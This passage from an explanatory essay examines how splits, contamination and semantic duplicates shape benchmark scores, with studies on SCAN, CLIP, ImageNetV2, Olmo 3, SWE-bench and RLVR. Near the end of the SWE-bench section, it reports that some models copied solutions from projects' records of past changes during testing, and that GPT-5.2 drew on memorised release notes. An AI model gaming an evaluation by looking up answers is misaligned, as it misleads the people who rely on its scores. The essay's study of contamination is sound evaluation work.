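For the length split, the researchers trained the network on all commands that take up to 22 actions and tested it on those that take 24 to 48. It got 13.8% right, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest test sequences. Some networks seem to have had trouble ending their output at the right point. When the researchers supplied the correct length, the design that did best on this split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the best overall design reached only 23.6%.

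In the new-word split, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, along with simple and complex commands for the other actions, such as "walk" and "run twice". The test consisted of complex commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The network got 0.08% of them right. When the researchers used "turn left" instead of "jump", it got 90.0% right.

So even two splits with the same description gave opposite results. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that "walk left" also involves turning left, an action that appeared in many training sequences, whereas jumping appeared only as the response to a single word. They concede that the training data may have given the network too little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", just as someone who has only ever heard "hello" by itself is right not to say "hello twice". They therefore added complex "jump" commands to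 the training data of the design that did best on this test. It still got only 38.3% of the other complex "jump" commands right with eight of them, and 88.4% with 32, which is more than a person would need.

The 90% accuracy on "turn left" doesn't show that the network learned the rule either. In a typical run, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes success on the random split as "fuzzy, similarity-based" generalisation, which fits these errors.

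According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake, Baroni and a co-author later criticised their own SCAN splits and made new ones in which all the words were familiar and only their arrangement was new, but the networks still didn't learn the rules. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was meant to test. When they reversed the task, so that a model had to work out the command from the actions, models that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well.

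Lake and Baroni also noticed that the shift depends on how one describes the data. If one writes the commands as rules, such as "to do $x$ twice, do $x$ and then do $x$", the training and test data for "jump" are quite similar. They differ greatly only in surface statistics, such as how often words occur together. The new-word split is therefore nearly ID for a learner that has the rules and far OOD for one that relies on word statistics.

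### How a prompt solved the length split

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the SCAN commands to a version of GPT-3 without further training. Their prompt contained eight examples of breaking a command into smaller ones and 14 of translating commands into actions. As *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains, the model reduces "look around right thrice and walk twice" to "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next.

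With this method, GPT-3 got 99.7% of the length split right, making 13 mistakes. It got 16.7% with ordinary examples, and 16.2% with the 14 worked translations but without breaking the problems down. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) takes results like this as a sign that the ability to combine known parts can emerge in a large model that learns from examples in its prompt.

The jump from 16% to 99.7% came from the prompt, since the model was the same. Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 translation examples to cover the full meaning of SCAN's commands, which is feasible because the grammar has only 20 rules. They also showed the model how to break a command into parts. Lake and Baroni's networks had to infer both the meanings and how to break commands down from the training data, and this was the ability the test was supposed to measure.

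The answer notation also shortened the long sequences. "Run around right thrice" takes 24 actions, but the model could write it as "turn right, run" times 4 times 3, which a program then expanded into the full list. The notation can't be the main explanation, though, because the prompts that scored 16% also used it.

The result also depended on the model, as an older version of GPT-3 got 60.7% right with the same kind of prompt. GPT-3's developers hadn't followed SCAN's split when they collected its training data, and SCAN had been public for years, so nobody outside can say which commands were new to the model. It probably didn't just remember the answers, because then it would have done better with the ordinary prompts. The best reading is that GPT-3 could apply rules it was given to commands longer than its examples. The recurrent networks were never tested on this ability, which is different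 from finding the rules.

In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "thinking, machine" becomes "ge". The examples in the prompt had two or three words. With the step-by-step method, GPT-3 got 94% of four-word lists right and 74% of twelve-word lists. Most errors were dropped or added letters. The gradual decline and the type of error suggest that the model had a procedure but carried it out imperfectly.

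### Why a small model ignores the thousands

In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on 10,000 of the million possible sums of two numbers with up to three digits. It got nearly 100% of the remaining sums right, but none of the sums of longer numbers.

The wrong answers followed a simple rule. Asked for 1,349 + 2,705, the model gave 1,054, which is the answer to 349 + 705. It ignored every digit from the thousands upwards, so for any two numbers $a$ and $b$ it computed

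$$f(a,b) = (a \bmod 1000) + (b \bmod 1000)$$

This matched the model's output for every pair of numbers below 10,000. A model that the researchers trained on multiplication did the same.

The reason is that the researchers had padded each number with zeros to five digits, so 349 became 00349. The first two digits were always 0 in training, and nothing showed how to handle any other digit there. "Add the last three digits" and "add all the digits" fit the training data equally well. In a variation, the tens digit was always 0 in training instead, and the model again got every ID sum right and every OOD sum wrong. The failure therefore came from a position where the digit never changed in training, rather than from the length of the numbers.

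Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of model and suggest that it might extend to large language models. There is good reason to doubt this, because all three models were tiny and had to give the sum without first working through any steps. Internet text also contains numbers of many lengths in many positions, so a model trained on it has data that contradicts the rule that ignores the thousands. The warning about scores still applies to large language models, since someone who saw only the results on the random split would have concluded that this model could add.

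### Materials that only look new

The failures on SCAN and in arithmetic might suggest that models usually fail once a split removes a whole group from training. In materials science, they mostly succeed. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which they left out one group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium or all those with a certain crystal symmetry. The models predicted a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. The score was

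$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the correct values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

Researchers tested two methods on a database of 146,000 materials by leaving one element at a time out of the training data. A neural network designed for crystals scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a much simpler method, which adds up many small decision trees, did so for 68%. Both methods failed on a few non-metals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When the researchers left out a type of symmetry instead, the network always scored above 0.95.

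To find out why most of the tests were easy, Li and colleagues plotted each material's representation as a point on a plane and measured how densely the training materials surrounded it. In one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in areas well covered by the training data, even though none of the training materials contained magnesium. In the same test with oxygen, 87% of the compounds lay outside such areas, and the network's $R^2$ on those was close to 0. Li and colleagues also reported that 92% of the materials with five or more elements lay in well-covered areas. An earlier study had presented good predictions for these materials as an emergent ability of deep learning.

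Magnesium was close to the models' training data because they represent an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. A crystal with an unseen symmetry can also be close to the training data, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry without changing its structure much. A language model given descriptions of the crystals had good ID scores but did worst in most of the tests with a missing element. It represents an element's symbol as a token like any other, so a symbol it has not seen provides little information about the element. How far the same split was from the training data therefore depended on how the model represented the crystals.

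This explanation may be circular, because the network's representations come from its own training, and a network that models magnesium well will place its compounds near familiar ones. The decision trees partly address this objection, because they use descriptions that chemists designed. When the researchers left out the whole fifth row of the periodic table, 93% of the test materials still lay in areas that the training data covered. Two-dimensional plots also lose information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the density doesn't predict errors perfectly.

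More training data reduced errors on the well-covered tests but helped little or increased errors on the distant ones. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. The errors shifted in one direction, possibly because the model had fitted more closely to a pattern that doesn't hold for hydrogen. Because the extra data were all of the same kind as the original data, the result doesn't show what would happen with more varied data or with a few hydrogen compounds.

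### How much to remove from CLIP's training data

Researchers faced a similar question about CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP does well on sketches and other unusual pictures of everyday objects, which many earlier models handled poorly. These pictures were OOD for models trained on ImageNet photos, but they may not be for CLIP, because it was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, including many sketches.

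In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. They found that LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

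This doesn't prove that the duplicates caused the better results, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION image that resembled a test image more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. The sketches were then as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's. After retraining, CLIP did worse on some of the tests, but its overall performance remained high. The researchers concluded that close resemblance can't fully explain the better results.

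In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and others removed much more. They built a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone. This model did significantly worse on renditions. They concluded that CLIP's earlier success came from "domain contamination", meaning that the training data included images in the same style as the test images, even where the content was different.

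These results are consistent if CLIP learns how drawings work in general. It could still learn this from drawings of other things after the closest matches were removed from its training data, but not after the drawings were removed too. Optimists are right that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, and reductionists are right that it needs sketches in its training data. The amount of data removed determines which claim the experiment tests.

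Near neighbours matter more in some fields. In 2025, David Graber and colleagues examined models that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. These models usually train on a database called PDBbind, and researchers compare them on a benchmark that has many close counterparts in that database. When Graber's group removed the counterparts and retrained leading models, the models' scores fell substantially. The group's own model kept a high score under the stricter split, so the remaining data were enough to learn from. Under the old split, researchers could not tell which models relied on near-copies.

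### A new test set made in the same way

Scores can fall even when nobody intends to change the distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images (ImageNetV2), following the original procedure as closely as they could, including the photo-sharing website and the approximate dates. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

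The obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. Let $\hat R_T$ be a model's error rate on the old test set, $\hat R_{T'}$ its error rate on the new one, and $R_P$ and $R_{P'}$ its true risks on the two underlying distributions. Then

$$\hat R_T - \hat R_{T'} = (\hat R_T - R_P) + (R_P - R_{P'}) + (R_{P'} - \hat R_{T'})$$

The terms on the right are the effect of tuning, the difference between the distributions, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. This suggests that tuning was not the main cause, because newer models came after more years of tuning and should have lost more if it were. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

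Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. A detail of how people select images therefore changed accuracy by about 11 points, equivalent to some five years of progress at the time.

Recht and colleagues would have liked a private test set for ImageNet, a second random sample that its creators had hidden for years, because it would have measured the effect of tuning directly. Their results suggest that the effect would have been small. For language models, the more important use of a private test set is to exclude questions that were in the training data.

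### When one score predicts another

Because the ranking barely changed, a model's old score was a good guide to its new one. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They found that ID and OOD accuracy often lie close to a straight line, if one first converts each accuracy to a position on the normal distribution:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

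$\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a model with 90% ID accuracy gets 78% OOD, and one with 98% gets 94%. The line held for satellite images from later years and for several variants of CIFAR-10, regardless of model type, size or training length.

They suggest this may happen because the shift moves the data in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a given model relies on, so the shift affects all models in much the same way. This does not hold if a model's pretraining data contain information about the shift. Such a model could do better than the line predicts, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to language models.

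The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy had exceptions from the start. Among models that got 95% on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For the camera traps, the relationship was clear with one choice of ID test photos and less regular with another. Adding random noise to images also weakened it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that models with higher ID accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy if the training data contain errors and the inputs have many irrelevant features.

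A better ID score is therefore often a reason to expect a better OOD score, but OOD performance still needs to be tested. The table lists the results by split. Because the results come from different tasks and models, the sizes of the drops don't show which split is hardest in general.

| Split | Claim it tests | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The model handles new items from the same mix | None beyond chance, as this is the baseline |
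| New test set, same procedure | The score survives small changes in how people select items | 11 to 14 points on ImageNet |
| By group or source | The model works for a new hospital, camera or chemical element | Small for most elements; 0 to 45 points for models with 95% ID accuracy at a new hospital |
| By date | The model works on later data | Varies; predictable from ID accuracy for satellite images |
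| By length | The model has a rule that extends to longer cases | From 99.7% to 13.8% on SCAN; from nearly 100% to 0% for small models on sums |
| By combination | The model can use a known part in new arrangements | From 99.7% to 90.0% for "turn left" and 0.08% for "jump" |
| Close matches removed | The model doesn't depend on near-copies | Small overall for CLIP; substantial for leading models of drug binding |
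| Whole style removed | The model can handle a style it has never seen | Significant for CLIP on renditions |
| Private | The score doesn't come from copying or tuning | Depends on how much of either there was; tuning probably had little effect on ImageNet |

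## Test items that are in the training data under other wording

Outsiders can't choose the split between training and test data for a commercial language model, but its developer can try to create one. In a step called decontamination, the developer searches the training data for items from the benchmarks it plans to report and removes any matches. How cleanly this separates the two sets depends on what counts as a match.

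### Matching by wording

Most developers look for shared strings. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a training text $x$, a typical filter flags $x$ as a match for test item $t$ when

$$G_n(x) \cap G_n(t) \neq \varnothing$$

OpenAI used $n = 13$ for GPT-3, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the disclosures for nine models and found values of $n$ from 10 to 20. Every method the developers described compares wording. Google mentions a check based on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain it.

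Long runs are useful because two texts rarely share one by accident. With $n = 6$, a filter would flag every programming exercise that begins "Write a function to find the". But changing one word in each stretch of 13 is enough to avoid a match when $n = 13$.

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the item "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". For example, it should turn [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's own solution works through a stack of unfinished lists. Spiesberger and colleagues found another solution in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That solution goes through the list and calls itself on each list it finds inside. The two programs do the same job with different variable names and techniques, and they share no run of 13 words.

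The second program is a semantic duplicate of the test item, which means that a model that learns to solve this program in training can also solve the test item. Soft contamination is the presence of such duplicates in the training data.

### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Olmo's developers published their training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. For a test item with numbers $u$ and a training text with numbers $v$, the similarity is

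$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. For each test item, a language model then judged up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets. The judging was necessary because similar texts often pose different problems. Even among matches with a similarity above 0.8, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The researchers then ran published filters on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data by matching words, which may have removed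 the easiest cases.

Most of these duplicates could have entered the training data without anyone leaking the test. Other MBPP problems are to find the volume of a sphere or the even numbers in a list, and any large collection of code contains those. The duplicates also vary widely in how much of the answer they reveal. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. These are the same problem if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, but the model still has to make that connection. Optimists would call this generalisation, and it resembles the reuse of methods that Ruis and her co-authors found with influence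 functions.

So the 76% is not the share of CodeForces problems whose answers Olmo could have looked up. The judging instructions were looser than the definition, as they also accepted a training problem that gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Some duplicates also give wrong answers. One computes the volume of a sphere in C, where integer division rounds 4/3 down to 1, so it returns three-quarters of the correct volume. But the count may also have missed duplicates, because the search skipped 99% of the pretraining data and the judge missed 30% of the training problems that people had marked as more general versions of a CodeForces problem.

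The search also found plain copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, was in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, although the developers reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since fixed the error.

### Training on one half and testing on the other

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo on copies or rewordings of the items in one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control, a different benchmark from a similar field. If a gain extends to the other half but not to the control, they call the generalisation shallow.

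| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| After copies, seen half | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| After copies, unseen half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| After rewordings, seen half | 85.7–87.5% | 28.0–39.2% | 55.1% |
| After rewordings, unseen half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Control | TrueDetective | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
| Control before training | 28.3% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
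| Control after rewordings | 28.3–29.8% | 49.3–50.7% | 67.0% |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects, and the rewordings were new stories built from the same or nearly the same clues. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When the researchers instead trained Olmo on the texts in its own data most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%. They conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than similarity of topic.

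For the unseen half, though, the training stories were further mysteries of the same type with good worked solutions, not duplicates. Mysteries with entirely new clues might have helped just as much, and the comparison with loosely similar texts doesn't rule this out.

A second experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. For a given MBPP item, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 examples overall. The researchers matched this rate by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with four rewordings of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, Olmo got 62.4% of the unseen mysteries right, compared with 51.0% for a model trained on the clean examples. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained similar amounts, with one scoring 68.9% instead of 59.0% and the other 74.7% instead of 63.3%.

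Olmo showed no gap after five passes, and about half of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' Python exercises. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data and only about 2.5 confirmed duplicates per CodeForces problem. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in training as those exercises.

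The duplicates also came at the end of training, and earlier ones may matter less. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that a model can forget even test items repeated 144 times in training if it is trained on more than five times the data that the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb recommends for its size. This is less reassuring for test items in post-training data, because the model has little further training in which to forget them.

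### How shallow the gains were

There is good evidence, at least for MuSR, that training on reworded items can raise a model's score on other items of the same benchmark. The evidence that these gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is much weaker.

On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, Olmo scored 28%, and guessing would score about 24%. A model could get somewhat better at weighing clues and still fail almost all of these mysteries, so a flat score is weak evidence that the model hasn't improved. One of the Qwen models did improve modestly on TrueDetective after training on the contaminated data.

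Rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped Olmo even on the seen puzzles, so there was no gain to classify as shallow or deep. Changing the clues' order, categories and wording together lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. By definition, a model that learns to solve a reworded puzzle can solve the original, but Olmo apparently didn't learn to solve the reworded ones, so a puzzle that meets the definition of a duplicate may not work as one for a particular model. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo's earlier training, and the control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

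The MBPP results go against the claim. Training on reworded duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That is a gain of nearly 12 points, compared with 7 on MBPP's own unseen half. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the MBPP gain could be chance, while the HumanEval gain is a little over two standard errors. The reworded duplicates were varied solutions with a comment above every line of code, and training on them may have taught Olmo to write better Python in general. Exact copies of the MBPP items didn't have this effect.

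Shallow generalisation therefore plausibly describes the MuSR result, although a better control might still have shown some transfer. It doesn't describe the MBPP result, and the ZebraLogic result can't test it. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking of benchmark gains, which they describe as confounded rather than illusory.

### New questions and practice for the test

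An older way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, the school word problems on which Apple's templates were also based. People wrote the new test, GSM1k, after seeing examples from the old one. Annotators who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Several models, including some from the Phi and Mistral families, did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

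A drop on new questions is good evidence of memorisation, but a model trained on contaminated data may show no drop. Training on rewordings raised Olmo's accuracy by 20 points on both the seen and the unseen mysteries, to 87.5% and 87.9%. Comparing only those two final scores would not have revealed the contamination.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean the broader practice of using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions because the benchmark is multiple-choice. They don't consider this malpractice, unlike training on the test data itself. But it makes models' scores hard to compare, just as exam results are hard to compare between a school that sets past papers and one that doesn't.

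Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune all the models they compare on the same task data before testing, so that each has had the same practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers found that after this fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same trend, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes. They also report that emergence, the seemingly sudden appearance of abilities once models reach a certain size, largely disappeared. A likely reason is that small models knew some of the answers but had trouble with the format.

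This result gives both sides some support. Practice accounted for part of the apparent progress on MMLU, as reductionists would expect, but not all of it, because accuracy still rose with computing power after every model had practised. The study predates the large-scale use of RLVR, which can provide far more practice on some tasks than the study's fine-tuning did.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes in SWE-bench

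A score can mislead because the model has seen the test items before or because the test is faulty, and two audits by OpenAI show why these causes should be kept separate. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

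One reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Faults like this lower the scores of models that weren't trained on the problems.

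The other reason was prior exposure, which raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes word for word. Gemini could reproduce parts of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. But OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model had memorised, so its published evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement.

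Exposure helps most where the tests are faulty, because a model that has memorised details of the project can supply what the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, a change recorded in the release notes. A filter that searches for the wording of the problem or the code of the fix could easily leave the release notes in the training data, even though they contain the missing detail.

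OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of exposure and no model could recite a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a team of engineers flagged 34.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

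These figures are about faulty tasks and don't measure exposure, nor do they mean that the scores were too low. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also look up answers during the test, which decontaminating the training data would not prevent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

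### Controls, new items and open data

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the main benchmark alone suggests shallow generalisation. If both scores rise, the skill may have transferred, or the training data may contain duplicates of both benchmarks. Either could explain the HumanEval result. Choosing a control is also difficult. If it is too similar to the main benchmark, the same training items may duplicate test items in both, and if it is too different, even a real improvement in reasoning may not raise the control score.

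Another remedy is to keep replacing the items, which rules out copies but not semantic duplicates. For example, the answer to a new programming exercise about the volume of a cone is already on the web. New items work better for unusual problems, and the search of Olmo's data found fewer duplicates for harder CodeForces problems. But new items can differ in difficulty from the old ones, as happened with ImageNetV2, and they don't show how much training a model has had on that type of question.

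Developers could also filter by meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items that combines shared wording, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. That makes about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but a pretraining collection has vastly more documents, and false alarms become a problem at that scale. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised 125 of 140 MBPP duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. If those rates held for 10,000 training examples including 4 duplicates, it would catch 3 or 4 of the duplicates and wrongly flag about 71 other examples. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the pairs in that test were harder to tell apart than most. A thorough filter would also delete much of what beginners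 learn about programming, and a developer would hardly want a product trained without it.

Outsiders cannot use these methods to check a model whose training data are secret. Olmo's ZebraLogic mistake came to light because its developers published their data, so it is not evidence that closed models are cleaner. Even with open data, a search can only show that duplicates exist. Measuring how much a score depends on them requires removing them and training the model again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with CLIP. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet tried to strictly separate training and test data for a large language model and verify the separation.

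## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Practice on similar items can raise a benchmark score, so a better test of general skill is whether training on one kind of task improves results on another. Optimists expect a model trained on mathematics and programming to get better at law or planning too, because all of these involve breaking problems into parts and noticing mistakes. Reductionists think that training improves a model on the kinds of data it covers and changes little else. They therefore expect shallow generalisation between fields as well as between benchmarks.

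### How RLVR works

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers, whereas RLVR reinforces those of its own attempts that pass a program's check. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at each problem and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The push towards or away from attempt $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rewards of the other attempts:

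$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 in the training update and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce at least one success in only 1.6% of groups of 16. RLVR therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

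Transfer matters most for tasks whose results no program can check. If a program can check the results, developers can train on the task directly, so it matters less whether training on other tasks would help. But nobody can write a program that decides whether legal advice is prudent or a research plan is worth pursuing, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve performance on such tasks only through transfer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even where automatic checks exist, they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

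### When the rules of a game change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule. For example, a jack, 6, 4 and 4 make 24 as 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 under the old rule and as (11 − 6) × 4 + 4 under the new one.

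With the new rule, the model's success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.0% after reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The model also learned to follow a route using compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right". Its share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. When the model had to read the cards or the streets from images, its scores again rose after reinforcement learning and fell after supervised fine-tuning.

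The study's title overstates its results. The model still fails at the card game 85% of the time, and the fine-tuned navigator's score of 1.3% suggests that it kept answering in compass directions, which would be a bad habit rather than a loss of spatial knowledge. The reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise its answer format. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), supervised training on answers from a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings. Still, the experiment shows that training on one rule can help with another, and that the training method affects whether it does.

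### New abilities or more reliable ones

Perhaps reinforcement learning transfers because it teaches new ways to reason, or perhaps it makes a model use more often what it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance of solving problem $x$ in one attempt is $p_x$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big]$$

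Suppose a base model, one that has only been pretrained, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RLVR, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The trained models could solve almost no problems that their base models couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding correct solutions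 but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did solve more problems than their base models.

One objection is that lucky guesses count as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such questions in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly helps. So base models have more ability than their usual scores suggest, but the evidence that RLVR narrows that ability is weaker.

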